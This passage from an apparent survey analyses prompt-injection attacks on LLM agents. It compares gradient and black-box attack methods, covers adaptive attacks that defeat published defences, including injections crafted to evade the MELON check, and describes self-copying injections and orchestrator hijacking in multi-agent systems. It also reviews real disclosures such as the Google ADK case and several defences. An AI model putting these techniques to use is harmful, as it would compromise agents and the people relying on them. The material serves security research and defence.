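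*AutoPI* (2026) cites a study in which adding learned attacks of just two types to a model's training made the model more vulnerable to an unfamiliar type, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. *AutoPI* also shows that a general search can miss effective attacks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by an unrestricted attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to one technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation.

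Developers could therefore count the techniques that succeed at least once, as *AutoPI* does, instead of counting successful messages. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) likewise argues for tracking how varied attacks are as well as how often they succeed. The researchers in Zorz's report applied this idea in PIPETTE, a system that sorts working attacks by technique and rewards the attacker model more for a new one. It also trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. After this training, attackers that revised their text about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 difficult tasks, and the Qwen3-4B agent completed 65% of its ordinary work, up from 62%.

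## White-box and black-box attacks compared

Hofer and colleagues tested GCG, which uses the victim's gradients, and TAP, in which a second model rewrites the attack after each answer, against the same agent on the same tasks. TAP, the black-box method, succeeded almost twice as often. This is unexpected, because a wholesaler that has the weights of the clinic's model should do at least as well as one that can only send it messages.

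### GCG and TAP on the same tasks

The tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's tools and data in four domains: office work (email, calendar and files), banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. Each test pairs a user's request with an action the attacker wants. The injection sits where outside text would appear, such as the body of an email. Hofer and colleagues chose five requests and four attacker goals in each domain, which gives 20 pairs per domain and 80 in total. The attacks targeted OpenAI's GPT-5 and two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma3-4B.

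GCG placed 15 tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it, and tested 256 candidates in each of 800 steps. It optimized for a sentence in which the agent agrees to act, because targeting the exact tool call succeeded less often in a smaller test (about 5% against 13%). TAP used GPT-5 to write the attacks and GPT-5-mini to score the victim's answers. Each method was run four times independently per attack, and each injection was then tested on the agent six times. The universal versions were trained on 18 pairs from three of the domains, with the travel domain held out.

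| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task TAP | 44.6% | 4.5% | 0.6 hours |
| Universal TAP | 45.2% | 4.7% | 2.4 hours |
| Single-task GCG | 23.0% | under 1% | 1.5 hours |
| Universal GCG | 24.1% | under 1% | 21.9 hours |

Only the Qwen3-4B column compares the two methods directly. Outsiders can't compute gradients through GPT-5, so Hofer and colleagues optimised the GCG attacks in that column on the open-weight models, then tried them on GPT-5 unchanged. They didn't run TAP on Gemma3-4B, because they found no suitable software for serving that model with tool calls.

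Success depended heavily on the domain. Single-task TAP succeeded in about 67% of trials on the Slack tasks, where a plain, unoptimised instruction already worked about 25% of the time. On the office tasks, universal GCG did as well as TAP or better. On the travel tasks, which were not used to optimise the universal attacks, universal TAP's success rate fell only slightly against Qwen3-4B but dropped to zero against GPT-5.

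Universal TAP succeeded in under 5% of trials on GPT-5, but it broke 30% of the pairs at least once, compared with about 14% for the single-task version. At a success rate of 4.7%, four trials per pair could break at most 18.8% of pairs, so Hofer and colleagues presumably count a pair as broken if any of its 24 trials worked (four runs with six repeats each). On the pairs it could break, the universal attack worked in about one trial in six, and the single-task attack in about one in three. A wholesaler that can reopen the negotiation two dozen times should worry the clinic far more than one that gets a single conversation.

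The two victim models were also vulnerable to different kinds of text. Injections that posed as a system override often worked on Qwen3-4B on the first attempt, but GPT-5 mostly ignored them and continued with the user's task. The injections that worked on GPT-5 either matched the document they appeared in, for instance as payment details on a bill, or presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete first. A filter for commanding language would miss these. GPT-5 also often asked the user for more details, which stopped attacks that relied on the agent acting alone.

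### The effect of the attacker model

Hofer and colleagues repeated all the TAP experiments with the weaker GPT-5-mini writing the attacks.

| TAP version and victim | GPT-5-mini as attacker | GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task, Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Universal, Qwen3-4B | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| Single-task, GPT-5 | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Universal, GPT-5 | 0.4% | 4.7% |

With the weaker attacker, universal TAP did worse on Qwen3-4B than universal GCG, which reached 24.1%. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on which model the attacker can use. Writing one text that works for many unknown tasks seems to take more skill than writing one for a known task.

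GPT-5-mini also complied less often. In its first set-up, 37% of the final injections were empty because it had refused in a format the program couldn't use. Some others contained a warning to the victim that they were attacks. Changing its instructions and the scoring cut empty injections to 2%, although refusals in the correct format rose from 10% to 21%.

TAP succeeded even though its judge, GPT-5-mini, often rated failed attacks as successes. Of the attacks it rated as successful, only 52.3% had worked against Qwen3-4B and 29.4% against GPT-5. A more accurate judge would probably have improved TAP's results.

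### Why random swaps matched the gradient

GCG's poor results might mean that gradients help little in this task. To test this, Hofer and colleagues ran a version of GCG that picks its candidate tokens at random. On the Slack and office tasks with Qwen3-4B, the random version succeeded in about 33% of trials and the ordinary version in about 25%. Pandya and colleagues had found similar results in their injection task.

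GCG uses the gradient only to choose which candidate swaps to test, and a random sample may already contain a useful one. Suppose 1% of all possible swaps lower the loss. Among 256 random candidates, the chance of at least one improvement is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or 92%. If the gradient doubles the share of useful candidates to 2%, the chance rises only to 99%. The gradient would matter more if useful swaps were rarer. If only 0.1% were useful, the same doubling would raise the chance from 23% to 40%.

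Hofer and colleagues suggest that the loss changes too erratically from one token to the next for its gradient to guide the search well. Random choices also explore more widely, so the search may be less likely to get stuck. But their test covered only two of the four domains and one small model, so it can't show that gradients never help.

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, found a similar result for jailbreaks. Their method, RAILS, also swaps tokens at random. They compared its simplest version with GCG on Meta's Llama 2 7B, giving each method the same suffix length and 250,000 evaluations. RAILS succeeded in 42% of cases and GCG in 45%, a difference within the margin of error.

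The full version of RAILS reached 80%, and much of the gain came from keeping a record of the search. A low loss means the model is likely to begin its answer as the attacker wants, but it may still refuse in the next sentence. RAILS therefore saves every candidate it tries. At the end, it tests the 50 with the lowest loss and 50 from other stages of the search to see which produce a complete harmful answer. GCG could keep such a record too, so the jump to 80% shows the value of careful selection and has little to do with whether an attack uses gradients.

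Random search of this kind is a grey-box attack because it needs the probability of the target output. These experiments suggest that output probabilities are very useful to an attacker and that gradients, at least as GCG uses them, add little more. ASTRA's gains over GCG suggest that other ways of using gradients may do better.

TAP doesn't always beat GCG either. In the jailbreak results that Nurlanov and colleagues collected from earlier work, GCG beat TAP on all five open models, with 43.9% against 7.3% on Llama 2. The TAP results predate GPT-5, so a weaker attacker model may explain part of the difference. Jailbreaks may also suit GCG better because they don't need an exact tool call.

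### Moving an attack to another model

If the clinic's model is closed, the wholesaler might run GCG on an open model and hope the result transfers. Hofer and colleagues tested seven other models with GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B, without optimising them further.

| Model | Single-task GCG | Universal GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
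| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The source rates are higher than in the main experiment because this test used 20 pairs and only injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. This selection also makes the transfer rates higher than an attacker would get from an untested injection.

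The target model's family seems to matter more than its size. Qwen3-235B has almost 60 times as many parameters as the source model but was only slightly harder to attack than Qwen3-32B. Models in one family probably share much of their training, although attacks didn't transfer reliably between the larger in-context learners trained on regression, which also shared a training recipe. If the clinic runs a large Qwen model, the wholesaler can therefore prepare the attack on a small one that fits on a single graphics card. A closed model from another family would protect the clinic well against this particular attack.

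Attack text optimised against several source models may transfer better than text optimised against one. RAILS can optimise a text against models that split words into tokens differently, which is hard to do with gradients. On Gemini Pro 1.5, Nurlanov and colleagues reached a success rate of 31.7% with their best single source and 51.2% with three sources. On GPT-4 Turbo, the best single source reached 14.6% and the best set of three reached 22.0%. These were jailbreaks of much older models, with up to 20 prompts per request. The results don't show how well the method would work on an agent that runs on GPT-5, but they suggest that tests with one source model underestimate transfer.

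Hofer and colleagues find support for the gap between families in a large public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, did not reveal it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

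Hofer and colleagues cite as evidence 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on no closed model. Dziemian and colleagues published those 95 as a separate set, presumably because they posed no danger to the closed models, so the number doesn't show what share of attacks fails to transfer. In the same competition, some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. Participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to the next, which may have inflated this result, but readable text probably still transfers better than GCG's strings of tokens.

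### Two benchmarks with mixed results

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for testing many attacks and defences under the same conditions. It also introduces a black-box attack that uses a small model, Qwen3-4B, to rewrite an injection in ten styles. The attack then makes the injection subtler if the defence detects it, or more forceful if the model ignores it. The table compares this attack with GCG on MultiNews, a set of news articles that the victim model must summarise.

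| Defence | Black-box rewriting | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 63% |
| PISanitizer (removes suspected injections) | 100% | 11% |
| DataFilter (also cleans the text) | 68% | 4% |
| PIGuard (detects injections) | 82% | 2% |
| SecAlign++ (trains the model to ignore them) | 44% | 86% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that their rewriting attack outperforms white-box optimisation, and it does against most of the defences, but GCG, the white-box method, does better against SecAlign++, a stronger successor to SecAlign. The rewritten injections read like the instructions that SecAlign++ trains a model to ignore, while GCG's token strings may fall outside what the training covered. The comparison on the other defences is tilted towards the rewriting attack, because it could adapt to each defence and GCG apparently couldn't. An attacker can also optimise GCG's strings against a particular defence,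 as Wang and colleagues did in FlashRT with a filter.

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares GCG with six handwritten attacks, all injected into long documents, such as a research paper that a model has to review. The best handwritten attack pretends to come from an authority, such as the conference organisers. On Llama-3.1-8B, both GCG and this attack succeeded every time on paper reviews and job applications. GCG did slightly better on email summaries (81% against 70%) and code reviews (92% against 87%), but with 100 documents per task, each rate is uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points.

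Liu and colleagues call optimisation a strictly stronger threat, but Universal GCG reached 71% and 87% on the two harder tasks, practically the same as the handwritten text. In their tests of defences, however, the same handwritten attack reached 97% and 94% on supposedly the same undefended model. Those figures match their results for another model, Qwen3-8B, so the tables may contain a mix-up. They tested no black-box search, so the benchmark can't show whether white-box or black-box access allows stronger attacks.

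On the newer GPT-5.6, the handwritten authority attack succeeded 61% of the time, averaged over the four tasks, compared with 8% when there was no attack. This is far above TAP's 5% success rate on GPT-5, but the goal was much easier. The victim was already going to write a review, so the attack only had to make it favourable, whereas an AgentDojo attack has to trigger an action with the right values.

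### Attacks tuned to a defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks to each defence and using a large budget. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, whereas the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

The attack on agents was an evolutionary search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The table shows some results on AgentDojo, where success means the search found at least one working injection.

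| Victim | Fixed template | Search | Median queries when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so restarting it several times might help more than a much larger query budget. The numbers aren't directly comparable with TAP's on GPT-5, which is a larger model and was tested on different tasks, with success counted differently.

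Human attackers did better still. In each of the 29 scenarios that both tried, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

Nasr and colleagues tested the gradient attack GCG against only one defence, a prompt that protects against jailbreaks, on a benchmark other than AgentDojo. GCG succeeded in 96% of cases and reinforcement learning in 98%. Hofer and colleagues cite this work as evidence that gradient attacks are the least effective on AgentDojo, but these experiments don't show that. Nasr and colleagues do call current gradient attacks unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text.

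One of their results shows that knowing how a defence works can help an attacker even without more access to the victim model. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The search reached a 76% success rate on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without knowing how MELON works. When the attacker model received a full description of MELON, it soon wrote injections meant to act only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

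Some of the defences also made agents much worse at ordinary work. With a detector from the company Protect AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its normal tasks, down from 74% without it, and the search still succeeded in 90% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make the agent commit to a plan before it reads any outside text, because in most of their scenarios such a plan is guaranteed to stop the attack. The clinic's agent can't plan a whole negotiation in advance because it has to respond to the supplier's offers, but it could settle a few things beforehand, such as which suppliers it may pay.

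### A white-box attacker can use every black-box method

Someone who has the weights can run the model privately, send it messages and read its answers. That person can therefore use TAP, evolutionary search or a trained attacker model as well as GCG. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of methods that need only black-box access, $\mathcal{W}$ the set available with white-box access, and $S(m)$ the success of method $m$ against a particular victim with a particular budget. Since $\mathcal{W}$ contains everything in $\mathcal{B}$,

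$$\max_{m \in \mathcal{W}} S(m) \;\geq\; \max_{m \in \mathcal{B}} S(m).$$

Hofer and colleagues tested one white-box attack and one black-box attack on Qwen3-4B. Universal GCG, which needs the weights, scored 24.1%, and universal TAP, which doesn't, scored 45.2%. An attacker with the weights can also run TAP, so that attacker can reach at least 45.2%. The comparison ranks two current algorithms at the budgets they had, but it doesn't show how much access to the weights helps. That would be the difference between the best possible scores with and without the weights, and neither score is known.

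The wholesaler could also combine the methods. It could have GPT-5 write a plausible order form, then use GCG to adjust a few tokens around it. It could also rank TAP's candidates by the exact probability of the target output, instead of relying on a judge that is wrong almost half the time when it reports a success. None of these comparisons tests such a combination, so a low success rate for GCG is poor evidence that an open-weight model is safe.

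The inequality assumes equal budgets. A wholesaler that can't afford to run a very large model has little use for its weights, and may do better paying for queries to the same model. However, no provider can limit or notice queries to a private copy.

### What a fair comparison has to match

Equal budgets are hard to define because the gap between the two attacks depends heavily on how the budget is measured. GCG tested 800 × 256 = 204,800 candidates per run, roughly 2,000 times the 100 or so that TAP's settings allowed, but a single-task GCG run took only 2.5 times as long as TAP's. That time comparison probably leaves out the computation behind GPT-5, which ran on OpenAI's servers. Plotting success against total compute, including the attacker model's, and separately against queries would be more informative. Compute is the main constraint for an attacker with a private copy of the model,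 while a provider can limit an outsider's queries.

The comparison should also use the same attacker model for both attacks. GCG had no language model to help with the wording and only optimised tokens around a plain instruction. Starting GCG from the text that GPT-5 wrote for TAP would show how much token optimisation adds to a well-written prompt. In PIArena, too, a language model helped with the rewriting attack but not with GCG.

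A fair comparison also requires both methods to attack the same victim, under the same defence, with the same goal. Hofer and colleagues optimised GCG to produce a sentence of agreement, but TAP's judge also had access to the agent's tool calls. In some runs where GCG's optimisation succeeded, the agent may therefore have agreed to act and then not acted.

Finally, a fair comparison requires the same number of attempts for both kinds of attack, counted in the same way. The 8,648 successes in the public competition are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those that participants submitted for judging. The rate of success per trial and the rate of succeeding at least once can differ just as much, as the results for GPT-5 showed.

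By these standards, the cleanest comparison is between GCG and the simplest version of RAILS, which had the same victim, suffix length, evaluations and number of final attempts. However, it compares grey-box with white-box access, and it tests a jailbreak on a model from 2023. A similar study for agents could use one open-weight model as the victim and give every attacker the same writing model and total compute. One attacker would see only the victim's answers, another would also see output probabilities, and a third would also have the gradients. Each attacker should be able to use everything available to those with less access.

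### When the goal is a belief or a policy

None of these studies compares white-box and black-box access when the attacker wants to change what the victim believes or how it responds to an opponent. None compares them on the leading models of late 2026 either. Only the owners of closed models could make that comparison on them.

The nearest result comes from Geng and colleagues, who planted false answers in documents that a model used to answer questions. Without a defence, the model gave the false answer in 81% of cases. SecAlign++ lowered this to 58%, and DataFilter only to 78%. Like the story about the factory fire, these texts may contain no instruction for a defence to find. The test was limited to one type of attack and one answer per false claim.

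The ranking from AgentDojo may not hold for these goals. Black-box methods may have a larger lead when the goal is a policy, because they can use the wholesaler's profit directly as a score. When the goal is a belief, a persuasive story might work better than GCG's token strings on questions the attacker didn't think of, so a fair test would have to include such questions.

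## Injections that pass from agent to agent

The clinic might divide its purchasing among five agents. One talks to suppliers, and the others summarise the offers, check the budget, prepare the order and pay. The wholesaler can write only to the first agent, which is four messages away from the one that pays. To reach the paying agent, an injection has to travel inside the messages that the clinic's own agents write to each other. In their survey *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) rate research on such interactions as still largely exploratory.

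### What a message must do to travel

At each hop, the injected text has to enter an agent's context, survive the agent's paraphrase or summary, appear in its output and then affect the next agent that reads it. If all of this happens with probability $s$, and the hops are independent, an injection passes $n$ hops with probability $s^n$. With $s = 0.8$ and four hops, that is

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41.$$

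About 41% of injections would reach the payment agent. At 50% per hop, only 6% would.

If all five agents run on the same model, the hops are probably not independent, because text that survives one summary is likely to survive the next. In the extreme case, the 80% of injections that pass the first hop would pass every later hop and reach the payment agent. The true share would therefore lie between 41% and 80%.

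Whether an injection survives being summarised also depends on the type of text. A string optimised with GCG depends on its exact tokens, so a summary would probably destroy it. A false claim about a factory fire could easily survive, because a good summary of the wholesaler's message would include it.

In a network, one agent may write to many others. Let $c$ be the number of agents that a compromised agent writes to before the injected text drops out of its context, and $s$ the share of them that it compromises. The injection tends to spread if

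$$R = c\,s > 1,$$

which means that each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. With five contacts and a 30% success rate, $R$ is 1.5. If a defence halves the success rate, $R$ falls to 0.75, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches only $1/(1-0.75) = 4$ agents on average before it dies out. That would stop an epidemic, but it might not save the clinic, because the payment agent could be one of the four.

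### Prompts that copy themselves

An attacker can raise $s$ by telling each agent to repeat the injection word for word. The injection in *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tells each agent to drop its task and copy the whole injection into its output. It also gives different jobs to different types of agent and includes a note where agents can add stolen data. The last agent in the chain leaves out the copy, so the user sees only the result, such as a link to a malicious site.

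The tests compared an injection that copied itself from agent to agent with a simpler one instructing the first agent to pass on a command once. In each pipeline, one agent read an email, PDF or web page and the others refined the answer. When all the agents could read the full message history, copying raised the success rate of scams, malware links and manipulated content by about 14% on GPT-4o and 209% on GPT-3.5. For data theft, the simpler injection did better in longer pipelines, probably because the self-copying one required agents to copy the text as well as cooperate on the theft.

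Copying mattered most when each agent saw only part of the history. In that setting, the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often than with a shared history, but the simpler attack struggled to compromise more than two agents. Limiting how much agents see of each other's messages therefore helps, but it may also hide information they need.

The attack succeeded more often on GPT-4o, the more capable model. When the attack failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored the injection, while GPT-3.5 more often did nothing or made an error. A more capable model may therefore be harder to compromise but more dangerous once compromised, because it copies the injected text accurately and carries out the attack correctly.

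Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. One agent started compromised, with its system prompt overwritten. The infection reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after an average of 4.7 turns, and all 50 in the largest after about 10.7. They conclude that it spreads more efficiently in larger towns, but any infection that roughly doubles its number of carriers each turn would show this pattern. Even if the number doubled exactly every turn, reaching all 50 agents would take six turns.

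The spread depended on the agents' memory. Before each conversation, the software retrieved three memories, chosen partly by how important a language model had rated them. GPT-4o gave the injection an average importance of 1.94 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns. When the injection also included a request for the highest rating, GPT-4o rated it 10 every time, and it spread to the whole town. A rating based on a memory's source instead of its wording would be harder to manipulate.

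Lee and Tiwari tried to defend against the attack by putting the sending agent's name in front of each message, so that the next agent wouldn't mistake it for a user's request. This alone lowered the attack's success rate by only 5%. Another defence, which inserts a special symbol into agents' messages, blocked every attack until the researchers changed the injection's formatting. Then 76% succeeded. The two defences together blocked all attacks, but the attacks were handwritten, and Lee and Tiwari warn that automatically generated ones might get through.

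Two other attacks from 2024 are early examples of the same idea. Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm, spread through simulated email assistants that retrieved old messages when writing new ones. The attacker needed only to send an email and know that the assistants worked this way. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) report in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that the worm's success depended on the model and on how the assistants retrieved mail. The worm's inventors built a filter that compares each new email with earlier ones in the thread to detect copies.

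Agent Smith used an image that the attacker optimised with white-box access to the agents' shared model. Agents pass on images without paraphrasing them, so the attack avoids the step where text is most likely to change. It works only if the agents can store and exchange images.

### Hijacking the orchestrator

An injection can also reach a powerful agent without copying itself. Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that reads the others' reports and decides which of them acts next. Triedman and colleagues planted text that looked like an error message and presented a harmful action as the solution. The agent that opened the file or web page containing this text reported the error to the orchestrator. The attacker's request now looked like a routine status report from a trusted agent, and the orchestrator asked another agent to fix the error.

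They tested three open-source frameworks with OpenAI and Google models from 2024. An attack succeeded if the system tried to run a program that would give the attacker remote access. The table compares the average success rates of an attack through a web page, three older injection templates, and a user openly asking for the same action.

| Framework | Hijacking | Older templates | Open request |
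|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 64% | not reported | 1% |
| AutoGen, fixed order of agents | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

The AutoGen averages may be too low, because the rates that the paper gives for the individual models average between 67% and 77%.

GPT-4o never carried out a direct request for the harmful program, but the hijacking succeeded in 58 to 90% of trials on systems running on it. A refusal by one agent didn't reliably protect the system. In one run, the coding agent refused to write the program, so the file-reading agent wrote it instead, with a warning not to execute it, and a third agent ran it.

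Hijacking a system with a false error message on a web page is indirect injection by the usual definition, though Triedman and colleagues conclude that it is a different threat. In their comparison, text suited to how a system works did much better than three generic injection templates, which almost never worked.

The attacker needed no access to the models. It was enough to know that the system included an agent that could run code, and to get the user's agents to open the page. Running the agents in an isolated container protects the rest of the user's computer, but not the data inside the container. On CrewAI, attempts to steal such data succeeded in 3 to 65% of trials, depending on the models and on whether the injected text came from a file or a web page.

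### Robots that share one prompt

Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, studied how an injection spreads between robots that share a single prompt. Their simulated robots had to put food in a kitchen fridge. At each step, GPT-4o-mini read all the robots' observations and chose an action for each robot in one call. The researchers added a false notice to one robot's observations, claiming that a mug and an egg were contaminated and had to be broken.

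With two robots, a notice in Alice's observations led Bob to act on it in all five runs, but a notice in Bob's observations never affected Alice. With three robots, a notice in Alice's observations affected Bob and Charlie in three of five runs each, while one in Charlie's observations affected neither Alice nor Bob.

Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the prompt, arguing that the model had already chosen Alice's action before it reached the notice in Bob's observations. However, both sets of observations were in the prompt, and a language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. The model may instead have given extra jobs to robots later in the list. When both robots had the notice, Bob performed an average of 7.2 harmful actions and Alice 2.4. Changing the order of the observations while keeping the order of the actions would help distinguish the two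 explanations. Without that test, the paper's advice to list agents with untrusted input last has weak support.

The pattern would also mislead a monitor. When only Alice had the notice, she mostly kept working on the food while Bob broke things, so anyone tracing the harm through the robots' actions would have blamed Bob. The team also finished its task in three of five runs, and an operator who checked only the result of those runs would have seen nothing wrong.

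When each robot had separate model calls, the injection spread from Alice to Bob in none of five runs, down from three of five. Five runs are too few to rule out a true rate as high as 45%. The robots also still shared a memory and a planner. After 11 other attempts failed, the researchers wrote a notice that presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food Bob was carrying. This claim entered the shared memory in all five runs and Bob's stated reasoning in four, but he broke the egg in only one, after he had finished his task. Stopping each robot as soon as its task is done would prevent such late actions. Separate memories would block the spread more completely, but the robots would lose information they use to coordinate.

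In this black-box attack, the attacker is supposed to know only the surroundings and the robots' names. But the researchers who wrote the successful variant also knew which parts of the system the robots still shared.

### Attacks on the links between agents

Agent-in-the-Middle (2025) places the attacker on the channel between two agents. The attacker can change a message after it leaves the sender, so the attacker doesn't need to fool the sender or make it copy anything. The attacker needs control of the channel, for example through a compromised message server, but not access to the models' weights. A cryptographic signature on the whole message would expose the change.

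*Agents Under Siege* (2025) assumes that the attacker knows the network's links. As Nagaraja and colleagues describe it, the attack splits a jailbreak into pieces and routes them past safety filters through links with limited capacity. Knowing the layout helps because the shortest route isn't always the most likely to succeed. For example, a route of three hops that each succeed 90% of the time works in 73% of cases, while a route of two hops at 80% works in 64%. Because the pieces may arrive out of order, the attacker optimises the text to work in any order.

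| Attack | Access to the models | Knowledge of the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Tiwari | Black-box | Rough roles and tools of the agents |
| Morris II | Can send an email | Assistants retrieve old mail |
| Agent Smith | White-box | Agents exchange images |
| Triedman and colleagues | None beyond planted content | Some agent can run code |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | Black-box | Agent names; shared memory for the last variant |
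| Agent-in-the-Middle | No weights, but control of a channel | Which messages to change |
| *Agents Under Siege* | The target's weights or a surrogate's, for the optimisation | Links, their capacity and the filters |

Most of these attacks depend more on the layout of the agents than on the models' weights. Keeping the layout secret is weak protection. Nagaraja and colleagues cite work in which carefully chosen queries made systems reveal how many agents they had, how the agents were connected, and their system prompts.

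### The Google ADK case

In August 2026, the security company Pillar Security described this kind of weakness in the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), which developers use to build agents (Lisichkin, 2026, *I'll Just Call You*). Some of the repository's agents sorted contributions from the public. Others had more authority and were meant to start only when a trusted project member asked for them in a comment.

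The public-facing agent posted its comments through an account with collaborator status. If an outsider's text got the agent to post a suitable comment, the software would treat the comment as a request from a trusted member and start the privileged agent. The software correctly checked that the account had permission, but it couldn't detect that the request had come from an outsider.

Lisichkin reported two versions of the problem to Google in June. In the first, an attacker could have forged a trail of reviews and approvals for malicious code. The second involved newer agents and could have exposed a long-lived access token and a key to a Google cloud project. Google accepted both reports and hardened the repository. By 2 July it had removed the agents' workflows described in the second report, and it confirmed the fix on 21 July.

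Google paid no reward for the first report, because an attacker would still have had to trick a maintainer into merging the code, but it credited Pillar publicly. It also considered the second problem less serious than it looked, since new code had to pass another internal review. When Pillar published its account on 3 August, Google had not yet decided whether to pay a reward for the second report. Human review limited the damage in both cases, though the first attack was designed to make reviewers less careful.

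Pillar calls this "the first practical, real-world case of agent-to-agent exploitation" in a production system. The vulnerable configuration was in production, but Lisichkin tested the first chain in a replica. Other researchers had already injected text into the live public-facing agent, which is the first half of the attack, but the account does not document anyone completing the attack there.

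Whether it was the first also depends on the definition. Fadilpašić reported on 13 July that one compromised agent on Google's AI platform could take over every other agent in its project (*Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, 2026). That article appeared after Pillar's reports to Google but three weeks before Pillar published. The attacker in that case started with permission to edit an agent, so it isn't an earlier example of prompt injection. Pillar may be right about the narrower claim, but it offers no review of earlier incidents to support it.

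### The October 2026 reports on MCP and A2A

Two months later, news reports described a similar danger in the protocols that connect agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links agents to tools, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. In *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* [AI agents have learned to infect each other with commands through MCP trust relationships], Antipov (2026) wrote that the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had shown injections passing from one agent to the next.

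The idea comes from Mohiuddin's May 2026 preprint, *Protocol Pivoting*, which presents three scenarios. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in June, describes the chain in four steps. An injection enters an agent's context, and the agent uses an MCP tool on an internal service. The first agent then delegates a task to a second agent, which inherits its trust. Finally, the second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

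The draft doesn't measure how often such a chain succeeds. The author tested a tool for finding flaws in MCP servers, but only on servers built to contain flaws, and left testing on production systems to future work. The draft is a work in progress that expires on 3 December and is not an agreed standard.

The October news was about a narrower problem that organisations had fixed. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five organisations had MCP servers that would contact addresses supplied by an agent without properly checking where they led. Anyone steering the agent could use such a server to reach internal systems. This is good evidence that the second step of the chain is realistic, but it doesn't show an injection spreading from agent to agent.

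Syed recommends that servers check the address at the moment they connect and that operators restrict which networks a server can reach. Developers can't rely on the protocol to do this. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, also finds that the specification falls short on security.

### Signed messages and limited privileges

Paul and Nandy ran the most detailed test of defences inside a multi-agent system, attacking a pipeline of six agents in 14 ways. Their first defence signs each message and records which agents contributed to it (its provenance). The second checks the format, length and content of text entering or leaving an agent. The third gives each agent only the tools its role requires, and the fourth looks for unusual patterns of communication. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

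| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| With signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| With text checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| With limited privileges | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| With pattern detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| With all four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

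Paul and Nandy report that the overall success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the four columns by their number of attack types (3, 4, 4 and 3) gives an average of 31.2% for the first row but 3.2% for the last. The discrepancy makes little difference to the conclusion.

The effect of signing is harder to explain. A signature shows which agent sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. If an injection fools an agent, that agent signs the harmful message itself, and the signature is valid. The Google ADK case was similar, since the comment came from an authorised account. The provenance record could help if the receiving agent distrusted everything that originated outside the system, but Paul and Nandy don't describe such a rule. Oddly, the text checks left the success rate between agents at 31%, although they were supposed to inspect those messages too.

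The researchers revised their 50 texts per attack type to get past the instructions in the system prompts, then kept them fixed when testing the four defences. The 4.2% is therefore a success rate for attackers who don't know about the defences, and the researchers acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might do better. Lee and Tiwari's attack on the special symbol and the robot researchers' twelfth notice each got through a defence that had stopped every earlier attempt, and Nasr and colleagues found the same for most of the defences they attacked.

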